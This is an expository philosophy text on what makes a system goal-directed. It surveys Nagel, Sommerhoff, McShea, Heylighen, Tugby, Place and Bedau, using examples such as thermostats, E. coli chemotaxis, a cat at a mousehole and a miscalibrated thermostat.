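Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines both plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it responds to disturbances, at least those within a certain range, by making changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A hunting falcon is plastic because it will make its way towards its prey from almost anywhere in a field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves or something gets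 in the way.

A system can be plastic without being very persistent. The snake, for example, can hit a frog from many positions, but it misses if the frog jumps during the strike.

Braithwaite counted different environments as different starting points, as well as different places in the same environment. Our two heated rooms differ in how they handle a change of environment. Both can warm up to 20 degrees from a cold start when it is 5 degrees outside, but only one can also do so when it is minus 5.

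Sommerhoff emphasised what would have happened if conditions had been different. A chicken pecks at a grain and hits it. A mechanical chicken that always pecks at the same spot might hit the grain too, so we could not tell the two apart by watching a single peck. But if the grain had been a little to the right, the real chicken would have pecked a little to the right. Sommerhoff called this sort of match between a response and its circumstances "directive correlation". The response must also be the right one, since a chicken that always pecked an inch to the left of the grain would be responding to where the grain was but would never hit it.

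Nagel gave the most formal definition. Tugby sets it out in detail, and we can apply it to the room step by step:

1. Choose a system and a state that it can be in, which Nagel labels G. The system here is the room together with its heater and thermostat, and G is being within about a degree of 20.
2. List the things that G depends on, such as the temperature outside and the share of the time that the heater runs.
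3. Find a change in one of these that would take the system out of G if the others stayed the same. Nagel calls this a "primary variation". If the temperature outside fell from 5 to minus 5 and the heater went on running half the time, the room would cool to 10.
4. Check whether the others do stay the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, over some range of primary variations, its parts adjust so that it stays in G or returns to it. Here, the heater goes from running 50% of the time to running 83%.

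The heater fixed at half power is useful because it shows what would happen at step 3 if nothing adjusted.

These steps refer to neither an inner state that stands for G nor the system's history. Tugby describes goal-directedness on this view as a "here-and-now" property. If the strip, the switch and the heater had come together by accident, the room would still be directed at 20 degrees.

The definition allows for degrees, since one system may cope with a wider range of changes than another. Our room can stay at 20 as long as the temperature outside is between minus 10 and 20. With a heater twice as powerful, it could stay at 20 even at minus 40 outside. The room would then be more goal-directed by Nagel's measure, even though the thermostat was the same. This is a little odd if we think of the goal as belonging to the thermostat, but more reasonable if it belongs to the whole heated room,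 as the definition implies.

Nagel added a condition to exclude cases like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. The things that adjust must be independent of each other, meaning that no law of nature ties the value of one to that of another at the same moment. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its two weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position.

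The thermostat passes the same test because, if we cut the wire to the heater, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature. The room with the fixed heater fails. After someone shuts the window, the room warms up because it is losing less heat, but the laws of cooling fix that loss given the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and there is no connection we could cut to make the loss independent of them.

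### How a bacterium reaches sugar

We can leave aside for now whether the dial setting represents 20 degrees, because some systems reach an outcome without having a setting for it. One is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*).

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn the same way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. Biologists call this a run. When some of the filaments reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. The bundle then forms again and the cell sets off in a new direction.

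In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown used a microscope that could follow a single swimming cell. When conditions were the same everywhere, runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. Their direction after a tumble was largely random, though somewhat more likely to be forwards than backwards.

A cell that picks its direction largely at random cannot turn towards sugar, but it can change how long it keeps going in each direction. Receptors on its surface bind sugar molecules, and the chemistry inside the cell compares how much they are binding now with how much they bound a few seconds ago. If the amount is rising, the next tumble tends to come later. Runs that lead towards the sugar therefore last longer on average than runs that lead away from it.

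A small difference in the length of runs is enough to bring the cell closer to the sugar. Suppose for simplicity that the cell can only swim towards the sugar or away from it, and that each tumble gives it an equal chance of going either way. Suppose also that runs towards the sugar last 1.2 seconds on average and runs away from it 0.9 seconds. After one run of each kind, which together take a little under two and a half seconds including the tumbles, the cell will be about 4 micrometres closer to the sugar, roughly twice its own length. If the sugar kept getting more concentrated, the cell could cover more than 6 millimetres in an hour.

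Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested the idea that such cells respond to changes over time, using the related bacterium *Salmonella*. In 1972 they rapidly mixed the cells into a solution that contained more of an attractive substance than their previous one. The substance was spread evenly, so no direction was better than any other. The cells still swam for some time with hardly any tumbling, as they would if they were getting closer to a source. We should expect this if the cells respond to improvement over time, but not if they need to detect where the substance is coming from before they extend a run.

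There is also reason to think that nothing in the cell needs to represent the sugar's location. Two identical cells could be swimming towards a grain of sugar from opposite sides, at the same distance from it. The amount of sugar around them has been rising at the same rate, so their internal chemistry can be the same, even though one has to swim left to reach the grain and the other right. The inner state that prolongs their runs therefore cannot specify where the grain is. It might still carry information about how conditions have been changing, and someone could argue that this makes it a representation of some kind, but it would not represent the place the cell is heading for.

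The bacterium is plastic, since it can reach the sugar from any side. It is also persistent, but only on average. Collisions with water molecules keep turning it, and even without tumbling it would lose its original direction after about ten seconds. If it is turned away from the sugar, it soon swims into water with less sugar. Rising sugar delays tumbling, so without that rise the cell tumbles sooner and gets another chance to go the right way.

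It is less clear that negative feedback directs *E. coli* towards sugar. Rosenblueth and colleagues ended by defining teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's present state and its final state. Nothing in *E. coli* measures how far the cell is from the sugar, or how far the amount of sugar is from some ideal. The cell does use negative feedback to return its rate of tumbling to normal once the amount of sugar stops changing, but this feedback doesn't control its distance to the sugar.

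Nagel's definition avoids the difficulty because it doesn't specify a mechanism. It requires only that the cell's parts adjust in ways that tend to bring it to the sugar, and that they could have failed to do so. Mutant cells show that such failure is possible, since some lack a protein that carries the signal from the receptors to the filaments, and they keep swimming smoothly however the sugar level around them changes.

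### Guidance from outside

If the cell does not register the sugar's location, it must depend on how the sugar is spread through the water. The biologist Daniel McShea bases a different account on this dependence. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that all apparently goal-directed systems have the same organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure. He applies this to thermostats, torpedoes, organisms looking for food, growing embryos, people pursuing goals, and evolution.

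McShea and Gunnar Babcock call the larger structure a field. The field is the chemical gradient around the food for a bacterium, the sound spreading from a ship for a torpedo, and the Earth's magnetic field for a sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) accept that plasticity and persistence are the hallmarks of goal-directed systems, but they treat these as something to explain, not as a definition. They explain both by the field. A torpedo can find its way from any point within the sound, even after a current pushes it off course, because the sound is present at every point. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) says that on this theory goal-directedness "requires no intentionality".

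Several of the examples in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) are persuasive. Young sunflowers turn from east to west during the day. They have a daily rhythm of their own, but they stop following that path in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp, which suggests that the movement also depends on the light. Dung beetles roll a ball of dung away from the pile at night, before other beetles can steal it. Beetles that could see the Milky Way went in straight lines, but they became disoriented when researchers put small shields on their heads to hide the sky.

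A field can also lie inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. If researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and then alter the electrical state of its body, the worm may grow a head at each end. It will grow two heads again after later cuts, although its genes have not changed. Babcock and McShea take this as evidence that an electrical field within the body guides the cells in rebuilding it. The result also counts against the idea, discussed in the tadpole example, that genes alone determine the form an organism grows towards.

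Babcock and McShea place every goal-directed entity between two levels: the mechanism below it, made up of its internal parts, and the field above it. They say the mechanism makes the behaviour possible, but "it is always and only the field that directs". A torpedo's electronics, for example, contain no information about where the ship is.

This seems right about where the ship is, but a goal involves more than a location. If an engineer connected the steering backwards, the torpedo would use the same sound field to flee from ships. A lamp that attracts a moth sends a cockroach under the skirting board. Dung beetles under the same sky leave the pile in different directions. The Milky Way helps each beetle keep to its direction, but it does not determine that direction, and it has nothing to do with getting away from thieves. In all these cases, the field helps explain how the system reaches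 the outcome. To explain why the system tends towards that outcome and not the opposite one, we have to look at how it responds to the field.

The thermostat is harder for the theory to explain than the torpedo. The obvious candidate for the thermostat's field is the air in the room, but two thermostats in the same air can act differently because of a difference in the devices themselves. If the air is at 19 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 will turn the heater on and one set to 18 will leave it off.

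As McShea acknowledges, his account of people is more speculative. He imagines setting off to post a letter. He stops to bring in the newspaper, takes a phone call in the car and detours around a closed road, but still ends up at the post office. He suggests that wanting to go there is a kind of field in the brain, within which his thoughts and movements can wander without getting lost. This may be a good description of how wants work, but it doesn't explain how his want can be about the post office, as it would be even if he never left the house.

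### Convergence

We can also define goal-directedness by looking at all the courses a system could take, regardless of where its guidance comes from. If many of them lead to the same state, mathematicians call that state an attractor. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium, and argues that this accounts for plasticity, persistence and negative feedback.

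A system at equilibrium can stay in its state without any supply of energy. An unheated room, for example, reaches the outside temperature and stays there. A room at 20 degrees on a cold day is far from equilibrium, because it will cool as soon as the fuel runs out. The proposal therefore fits the thermostat well, but on its own it also seems to fit the heater fixed at half power. When it is 5 degrees outside, the room with that heater also tends towards 20 degrees from any starting temperature, and it needs fuel to stay there. The difference appears only when the weather changes, because the attractor then moves to a new temperature with the fixed heater but hardly moves with the thermostat.

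A related definition requires "coherent dynamical convergence". Different starting points and disturbances must all lead to the same outcome, and the system's responses must make that outcome harder to prevent. "Coherent" is naturally read as meaning that the responses together favour one outcome and don't just happen to cancel each other out. Being hard to disturb is not enough to meet this definition. Thick walls would make it harder for the cold to change the room's temperature, but only by slowing every change, including a change back to 20.

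Like Nagel's, this definition refers only to causes. It covers "implicit" goal-directedness, and the term "explicit" applies only to systems that represent the goal. The distinction is close to the one between the generalised and strict senses of a goal. Under it, an animal could have both kinds of goal-directedness, representing one outcome while its behaviour converges on another.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require more than convergence. They say that genuinely goal-directed behaviour must begin as an action aimed at the goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy on the way, and end appropriately, for example when the agent registers success or gives up. They also connect each goal to the way a whole organism maintains itself. A falcon that spots a vole and chases it until it either catches it or gives up seems to qualify. A thermostat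 compensates for disturbances, but its activity has no end point and does nothing to maintain the thermostat itself.

The table below applies these accounts to three of our cases. Some answers are our inferences, because the authors did not discuss every case.

| Account | Room with a thermostat | *E. coli* | Room with a heater fixed at half power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the cell need not respond to its distance from the goal | No |
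| Compensation by independent parts (Nagel) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guidance by a larger field (McShea) | Yes, though the air does not contain the setting | Yes | Perhaps, to a slight degree |
| Far-from-equilibrium attractor (Heylighen) | Yes | Yes, if cells gather at the sugar | Yes, in steady weather |
| Coherent dynamical convergence | Yes | Yes | Only if we ignore changes in the weather |
| Beginning, compensation and ending (Barandiaran and Rama) | No | Unclear | No |

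The last column has the most disagreement, and much of it depends on which disturbances we consider. If we only opened windows, we would have some reason to say that the fixed heater directs its room at 20 degrees. Changing the weather rules this out, but a night at minus 15 would rule out the thermostat too. Nagel would say that the thermostat's room is directed at 20 degrees over a certain range of disturbances, which is probably the best answer. On that view, a claim about a system's goal is incomplete until we say which disturbances the system can overcome.

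The accounts also differ about evolution. Pittendrigh wanted to separate the goals of organisms from any plan in evolution, whereas McShea lists evolution among the systems that a larger structure directs. He and Babcock treat the food, climate, predators and parasites around an organism as an ecological field. A population that moves towards some form because of such a field would be goal-directed in the same sense as a turtle swimming to its beach, although presumably to a different degree. This would not require foresight, because the field has to exist only while the population is changing.

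## Can a system aim at what it never reaches, or at what does not exist?

Readers can admire Sherlock Holmes although he never lived. Brentano thought that nothing physical could be directed in this way at something that does not exist. If a simple system can be, then either Brentano was wrong or the system has more aboutness than it seemed to have. We also need another way to identify a goal that a system never reaches, because we identified the thermostat's goal by finding that the room stays near 20 degrees in changing weather.

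Tugby calls this "the problem of failure". The cases he discusses involve different kinds of failure, and an answer that works for one may not work for another.

### A machine, a salmon and a cat

Some systems miss because they are badly adjusted. One is Rosenblueth and colleagues' light-following machine, which overshoots by more each time because nothing damps its feedback. Suppose the machine measures the angle between its heading and the light, then turns towards the light by k times that angle. If the angle is e before the turn, it is (1 − k) × e afterwards. A change of sign means the machine has turned past the light.

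| Strength of the turn (k) | At the start | After one turn | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10° | 5° | 2.5° | 1.25° |
| 1.5 | 10° | −5° | 2.5° | −1.25° |
| 2.5 | 10° | −15° | 22.5° | −33.75° |
| −0.5 (wired backwards) | 10° | 15° | 22.5° | 33.75° |

The machine settles on the light if k is between 0 and 2. Above 2 it never does, so a definition that requires a system to reach its outcome implies that the machine is not directed at the light. But at 1.9 the machine swings back and forth many times before it settles, and at 2.1 the swings look much the same but slowly grow. It would be odd if such a small change in k took away the machine's goal. The overshooting machine also differs from the one wired backwards, because it turns towards the light each time and the other does not, even though both miss by the same amounts.

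In other cases, the system's target is missing. A salmon heading for the stream where it hatched finds the last part of the way largely by smell. Suppose the stream dried up while the salmon was at sea. Nothing is wrong with the fish, and it sets off as salmon normally do, but there is no longer any route to its stream, so its behaviour seemingly cannot be plastic. Tugby gives the example of scientists who search for an element that does not exist, though unlike the salmon, they have the element in mind.

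The American philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat might be waiting for a mouse, but it could also be waiting for a bird, so we cannot tell from its crouching which outcome it has failed to reach. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who cries at night when nobody wakes up. The baby might have wanted milk, a cuddle or someone to play with. Tugby thinks that there should be a fact about which he wanted, even if nobody can discover it, and that a theory based on behaviour has trouble explaining what that fact consists in.

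### What would have happened

An obvious fix is to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances. When it is minus 15 outside, the room with our thermostat gets no warmer than 15, but on a milder night it would have reached 20. If the stream had been running, the salmon would have swum up it. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals, and Tugby thinks they are the best chance of defining goals without mentioning purposes or intentions. Sommerhoff and Nagel had already put some of their claims in this form.

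The system has to reach the outcome across a range of circumstances. The room with the fixed heater showed that one favourable circumstance is not enough.

With that condition, the repair works well for the salmon, and it does not require the missing stream to influence the fish. Nissen and Garson, two critics whom Tugby cites, object that a system with negative feedback needs signals from its target, and a nonexistent target sends none. But the signals can come from whatever the system uses to find the target. The Earth's magnetic field would still guide a sea turtle to the right stretch of coast if a storm had washed its beach away.

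The repair works less well for the overshooting machine, which will overshoot the light wherever we move it. We would have to change the machine itself, and if any change is allowed, we can give it almost any goal. But a small change is enough here. If the machine turned less strongly in the same direction, it would settle on the light. The same change would only make the backwards machine turn away from the light more gently. This gives us some reason to say that the overshooting machine is directed at the light but badly adjusted, although how small the change has to be is partly a matter of judgement.

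The cat would have pursued a mouse, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also have gone after a bowl of cream. So the fact that it would have pursued a mouse does not show that it was waiting for one, because the same reasoning would show that it was waiting for cream.

We can do better by asking what would change the cat's present behaviour, and not only what it would do next. If the smell of mice had come from a hole on the other side of the kitchen, the cat would probably have crouched there. If someone had moved some cream from one closed cupboard to another, the cat would have stayed where it was. Sommerhoff found the same sort of match between behaviour and circumstances in the chicken's peck. Here it suggests that the cat is waiting for a mouse rather than for the cream or the bird, but it does not show whether the cat is waiting for a mouse in particular or for any small animal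 that smells like one. Similar tests might show that milk, a cuddle or a game would each have stopped the baby's crying. Perhaps the baby wanted relief and nothing more specific, in which case there is no further fact about what it wanted.

### Why the definition keeps failing

These tests are useful as evidence. Tugby's objection is to turning them into a definition, and he develops it with this version:

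*The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, if a mouse came out of the hole, the cat would catch it, adjusting its behaviour as necessary.*

Suppose the cat's owner will offer it a piece of fish, which it prefers, as soon as a mouse appears. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and take the fish. The definition therefore implies that the cat was not waiting for a mouse, even though it was. Tugby finds similar cases in earlier criticism of Nagel. In one, a man wants to unlock a door but would give up if he saw how intimidating the lock was. In another, a man wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he started.

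Tugby noticed that philosophers had met the same obstacles when they tried to define dispositions, which are properties such as fragility or solubility. A simple definition of "fragile" is that a thing would break if something struck it. In 1994 C. B. Martin showed how such definitions can fail. He imagined a live wire connected to a device, which he called an "electro-fink", that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow through the conductor, but the wire is live until something touches it. The owner with the fish is like Martin's device, because starting the test removes the property we are testing for.

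Place (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, replied that Martin had mistaken the form of the conditionals involved, which is not simply "If p then q". That may save the idea that dispositions are a matter of what would happen, but a definition must still be worded to allow for interference. David Lewis's definition does this by requiring the object to keep the inner property responsible for its disposition long enough to respond. The wire in Martin's example loses that property, so it is not a counterexample to this definition. Similarly, we could require the cat to keep certain physical and psychological features long enough to catch the mouse.

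We then have to say which features we mean. If they include wanting to catch a mouse, we have defined the cat's goal in terms of itself. This circularity is less of a risk with a thermostat, because we can list its metal strip, switch and wire without mentioning a goal.

Lewis's version also has counterexamples, and Tugby again finds parallels among goals:

| | Disposition | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Something outside prevents the result, although the object or animal has not changed | A pile of uranium can start a chain reaction, but boron rods would absorb the radiation. | A bird of prey hunts to kill, but unusual shadows disorient it whenever it attacks. |
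| The result would occur without the corresponding disposition or goal | A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but someone who hates the noise it makes would tear it apart if anything struck it. | The cat would go after cream, although it is not waiting for cream. |

Woodfield considered, on behalf of the theories he was criticising, a clause saying that the result would occur if no obstacle got in the way. The clause needs a general description of what counts as an obstacle, because we could never list them all. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the result, the definition becomes empty. A stone would grow leaves if nothing prevented it, but this does not show that it is directed at growing leaves.

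We can't identify a system's goal by what it would do in ideal conditions, because we have to know the goal to say which conditions are ideal. Scheffler also imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. In Tugby's version it is freezing outside, and if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay. To say that this weather is not ideal for the dog, we already have to know what it is trying to do.

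A less strict approach requires the result to occur in a suitable proportion of cases. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed this for dispositions, and Tugby considers it one of the more promising recent ideas, though he notes objections to it, including another charge of triviality. Applied to goals, it would handle the case of the owner and the fish, since there is rarely someone waiting to distract the cat when a mouse appears. It would not help with a machine that overshoots every time.

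Tugby's examples make a complete definition look unlikely, though he does not claim to have proved that one is impossible. However, few useful concepts have definitions that hold for every imaginary device, and we can recognise a live wire without one.

Tugby has a further argument, which does not depend on strange examples. Something must make it true that the dog would leave if the door opened, and he thinks the natural answer is the dog's goal or intention. If so, the goal explains the counterfactual, and we cannot also use the counterfactual to explain the goal. This is persuasive about the dog. But if the room cooled, the thermostat would turn the heater on because its strip would bend and close the switch. That explanation does not need to mention a goal, so Nagel can say that the mechanism makes the counterfactuals true and that the system has its goal because of them.

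### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby thinks that goal-directedness is a real property of a system and that we should stop trying to define it in terms of anything else. He bases this on a theory about properties in general. On one traditional view, things with properties such as mass or charge behave as they do only because of separate laws of nature. Believers in powers think that the properties themselves dispose things to act. On their view, salt dissolves in water because it has the power to do so, and it has this power even if nobody ever puts it in water.

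Tugby develops this using Nick Kroll's work. Kroll holds that to have a disposition is to be in a state directed at an end. When something activates the disposition, either the end comes about at once or a process begins that would reach the end if uninterrupted. This condition about interruption resembles the one about obstacles, but Kroll takes directedness as basic and treats the condition as one of its consequences, not as its definition.

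On this view, all powers, including the charge of an electron, have ends, but Tugby reserves the word "goal" for the ends of powers that are plastic and persistent. A marble has the power to roll, but unlike a homing missile, it does not correct its path if someone pushes it off course. A missile in storage still has its goal in a latent form, just as salt in a jar is still soluble. Tugby is inclined to allow goals even where there is only a little plasticity and persistence.

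On this theory, a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. Tugby says that a bird of prey that regularly fails to kill can still have the power to kill if it has the right anatomy and psychology, even if the interference comes from inside the bird. He could presumably say that our overshooting machine has the power to find the light, and that its own excessive strength interferes. But the machine also has the power to swing back and forth ever more widely, and it exercises that power every time. We therefore still need a reason to count the light as its goal and the swinging as a fault. The best reason seems to be the one we already had, that the machine turns towards the light and would settle there if it turned less strongly.

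The philosopher David Armstrong complained that an object with an unexercised power "points to a thing that does not exist". If a lump of salt never dissolves, there is no dissolving for its solubility to be directed at.

Tugby answers by distinguishing a type of event from particular events of that type. Solubility is directed at dissolving in general, not at a particular lump dissolving. To allow for the possibility that nothing ever dissolves, he accepts a view that goes back to Plato, on which types exist as abstract things even without examples. The salmon could similarly be directed at the type "reaching the stream where it hatched", which exists whether or not the stream does.

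This is a lot to assume in order to explain a fish's behavior. Other defenders of powers avoid the assumption by denying that directedness is a relation between two things. On their view, we can describe how something is disposed to behave even if there is no further thing that its disposition points to. That seems simpler, and it resembles Brentano's own late remark that thinking is only "quasi-relational".

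Appealing to powers helps least with the cat. According to Tugby, a system's goal is whatever its characteristic powers are directed towards, but the cat has the powers to catch mice, catch birds and drink cream all at once. Tugby does distinguish powers that a thing has now from those it could acquire. A kind doctor, for example, has the anatomy to commit murder but would have to change greatly before she could bring herself to do it. The cat needs no such change to drink cream. Tugby could say that only its mouse-catching power is active while it crouches, but that would leave Scheffler's question of why the crouching exercises that power and not another.

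### Does a brittle glass have intentionality?

Some philosophers draw a bolder conclusion from the fact that dispositions can be directed at what never happens. In 1986 Martin and Karl Pfeifer argued that the usual marks of intentionality fail to separate mental states from physical dispositions, and concluded that the marks were faulty. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, accepted much of their evidence but suggested that Brentano had been wrong about what the marks identify. On Place's view, every disposition, mental or physical, has intentionality.

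Martin and Pfeifer had used a different and sometimes contrived example for each mark. Place tested all of them on the same two sentences, "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". He found three similarities:

- **The event need not happen.** Joe may never eat an apple, and the glass may never break.
- **The state is directed at the event.** We have to mention eating to say what Joe wants, and breaking to say what the glass is liable to do.
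- **The event is indefinite until it happens.** If Joe eats an apple, it will have a particular size and colour, but he need not want an apple of any particular size or colour. If the glass breaks, it will break into a particular number of pieces, but it is not liable to break into any particular number.

Place's choice of "to eat an apple" instead of "an apple" matters for goals because the apple may already be in the bowl, but if Joe still wants to eat it, he has not eaten it yet. Likewise, a salmon's arrival does not exist while the fish is on its way, even if its stream does. Any system on its way to an outcome is directed at something that does not yet exist, so this kind of absence cannot be a special sign of a mind.

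The glass failed a further test. Suppose that the red apple on the left is the apple that Jane picked. If Joe does not know this, he can want to eat the red apple on the left without wanting to eat the apple that Jane picked. Place tried repeatedly to construct a similar example for the glass and concluded that none was possible. He did not think this counted against his view, because he thought the mark belonged to how we report what people say or would say, and not to the states themselves.

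George Molnar went further in *Powers* (2003), holding that physical powers literally are intentional states. Tugby observes that this means even an electron has intentionality. Bauer (2022) also defends physical intentionality and extends the comparison to further marks of intentionality, including directedness at impossible objects, though he does not think these marks are essential to it.

Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, objects that such claims suggest panpsychism, the view that everything has some kind of mind. He argues that a functionalist account, on which we understand a disposition through its causal role, has the same advantages without suggesting panpsychism. The charge of panpsychism is not quite fair, because Place and Molnar deny that whatever has intentionality has a mind. Mumford's argument for functionalism is stronger, because if we can describe what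 the glass would do without using the word "intentionality", we need to know what the word adds.

It may also hide a difference between the two cases. Molnar supported the comparison by pointing out that nobody can predict exactly where some electrons will end up, just as someone can think of a glass as being on the bar without thinking of it in any particular place. Tugby sides with Alexander Bird, who replied that the thinker has left out a detail, whereas the electron has several possible futures and nothing has yet settled which will occur. Place's window seems to be like the electron. It isn't liable to break into any particular number of pieces, since the number will depend on how something hits it.

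Belief and memory raise a larger problem for Place. Wanting suits his account because a want is directed at something that has not happened yet, but the woman's memory of rain in Lisbon is about something already over. Place could say that the memory is a disposition too, perhaps to pack an umbrella next time or to say "It rained" if someone asks. But that disposition would be directed at packing or speaking, not at the rain she remembers.

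Place's argument therefore helps to separate towardness from aboutness, although he meant to bring physical and mental states together. He shows that a state can be directed at an event that never happens, even when no mind is involved. What he calls intentionality does not include presenting an object in one way and not another, so it is not enough for aboutness. It is also not enough for having a goal. A brittle glass is liable to break, but if someone wraps it in a towel, nothing in the glass adjusts to make it break some other way.

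The proposals succeed with different cases:

| Proposal | The machine that overshoots | The salmon with no stream | The cat at the mousehole |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system would do in other surroundings | Does not help | Solves it | Allows both the mouse and the cream |
| What would change its present behaviour, or a small adjustment to its parts | Favours the light | Adds little | Favours the mouse over the cream, but not over similar prey |
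| Goal-directedness as a power (Tugby) | Allows for failure but does not pick out the light | Solves it, if powers can be directed at what does not exist | Does not help |
| Intentionality in every disposition (Place and Molnar) | Allows for failure but does not pick out the light | Removes the suspicion that only minds can be directed at what is absent | Does not help |

Two other answers to the cat's case are that its goal depends on what natural selection favoured such behaviour for, or that it depends on what the cat represents. The second answer would also help explain goals that nothing could ever reach.

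### Impossible goals

Ehring, another critic of Nagel, imagined a man named Smith who wants to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. We cannot easily say that Smith would succeed in better circumstances, because the laws of physics rule out success in any circumstances. It is also strange to say that he has the power to succeed.

Tugby considers two possible solutions. One is to accept that people acting on intentions have goals in a different way, which would mean giving up a single account of goals. The other is to allow powers for things that the laws of physics forbid. For example, a car might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, though no such surface could exist. His abstract types can cover such cases, but he doubts that they cover what is logically impossible. Suppose a mathematician spends years working on a proof of a false conjecture. Tugby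 leaves open whether her behaviour is really directed at proving it. If it is, he says, it may be a kind of goal-directedness that involves no corresponding power.

Smith and the mathematician both have an outcome in mind. It is harder to find a simple system with an impossible goal. Suppose a freezer's electronic control accepts any number, and a child sets it to minus 300 degrees Celsius. The lowest possible temperature is about minus 273, so the freezer runs all the time. It would do the same at minus 280, and no change in the weather or the machinery could make the two settings produce different temperatures. Its behaviour therefore gives us no reason to say that it is directed at minus 300 rather than minus 280, or at either of them rather than at getting as cold as it can. Smith, however, can aim at twice the speed of light and not at three times, even though he will never reach either.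 The only comparable difference in the freezer is the number stored in its control, and that distinguishes the two goals only if the number represents a temperature.

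## What makes an outcome the system's own goal?

We could not tell from the freezer's behaviour which temperature it was aiming at, if any. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues more broadly that we could know everything about how a system behaves and what causes that behaviour, and still not know whether it has a goal. We would also need to know whether its behaviour is good for anything.

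### Pendulums and the good

His argument begins with a marble in a bowl. The marble reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, so it is both plastic and persistent, but few people would say that it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring a system's variables to be independent of each other. Bedau finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, so he tries several versions of the requirement:

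| Requirement | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes its length independently of gravity. |
| At least two independent forces restore it | A pendulum with a steel bob passes if there is a magnet underneath. |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The body's control of water in the blood fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. |
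| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbances | Any working goal-directed system fails, because it matches its response to the disturbance. |
| They are independent apart from the match that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, because the match depends on the bowl and would end if someone sliced off its sides. |
| The link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | A pendulum could pass if its length depended on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. |

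The sliced bowl matters most for our heated room. The thermostat passed Nagel's test because cutting its wire would leave the heater free to be on or off at any temperature. If slicing the bowl does the same for the marble, the test cannot distinguish the marble from the thermostat. But the cases differ slightly, because a disconnected heater can be either on or off at 15 degrees, whereas a marble on a flat surface has nothing pulling it back to the middle, wherever it is. Nagel may therefore be able to exclude the marble. It is harder to answer Bedau's general point that making a pendulum more complicated does not seem to give it a goal.

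Bedau suggests that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour benefits nobody. If an animal kept its balance using an organ with something like a marble in a bowl inside it, the marble would move just as before, but it would belong to a system with the goal of keeping the animal upright. Bedau argues that the complexity of the animal's other parts doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system is complicated too, and a marble in a bowl would not gain a goal by being part of one.

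Bedau uses "X is good for Y" to mean roughly that Y has interests of its own, which do not depend on how much anyone else values Y, and that X promotes those interests or is part of them. Water is good for a plant, although the plant presumably does not care about it. Water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but Bedau denies that it is good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool cannot be better or worse off. He admits that explaining the difference would require a theory of value, but he does not think this makes goals unscientific, because we can investigate whether water makes a plant healthier.

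Woodfield's calf is a problem for this proposal. Sucking the cow's tail does the calf no good, yet it seems to be what the calf is trying to do. A thermostat in an empty house raises the same problem. Keeping the rooms at 20 degrees may benefit nobody once the tenants have left, but it still seems to be the thermostat's goal. Bedau could reply that sucking normally benefits calves and heating normally benefits tenants. That is reasonable, but we then have to explain what makes a case normal, and the obvious explanations refer to how calves evolved and why people make thermostats.

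### How a system can make a mistake

Suppose someone drops our thermostat and bends its metal strip, so that it holds the room at 26 degrees when the dial is set to 20. It still corrects for cold nights and open windows as well as it did before. By Nagel's definition, the room is now directed at 26 degrees and everything is working perfectly, but most of us would say the thermostat is broken.

Nagel can allow for temporary misses. If an open window cools the room to 23, the room is off target until it warms up again. But he cannot say that 26 is the wrong target. Asking what a small adjustment would do, as we did with the machine that overshot the light, doesn't help either, because turning a screw slightly could bring the room to 20 or to 32, depending on the direction.

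Barandiaran and Rama make a similar objection to defining goals simply as attractors. If a system's goal is wherever it ends up, the system cannot fail. Since all organisms die, this would also make death their main goal. Heylighen's requirement that a goal be far from equilibrium would exclude death, but not the room at 26.

If a system can make mistakes, its goal must provide a standard by which it can do well or badly. Philosophers call such a standard a norm. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) base their account of goal-directedness on norms, without assuming that norms involve intentions, consciousness or obligations. They give the example of blood, which has to clot after an injury and not at other times, in the right place and in the right amount.

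They argue that living things respond to markers of a situation rather than to the situation itself. For example, blood has no receptor for injuries. A torn vessel exposes a large protein called collagen. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along the collagen. Platelets can also come into contact with this sequence on a fatty deposit in a diseased artery. A clot may then form where there is no injury and block the artery.

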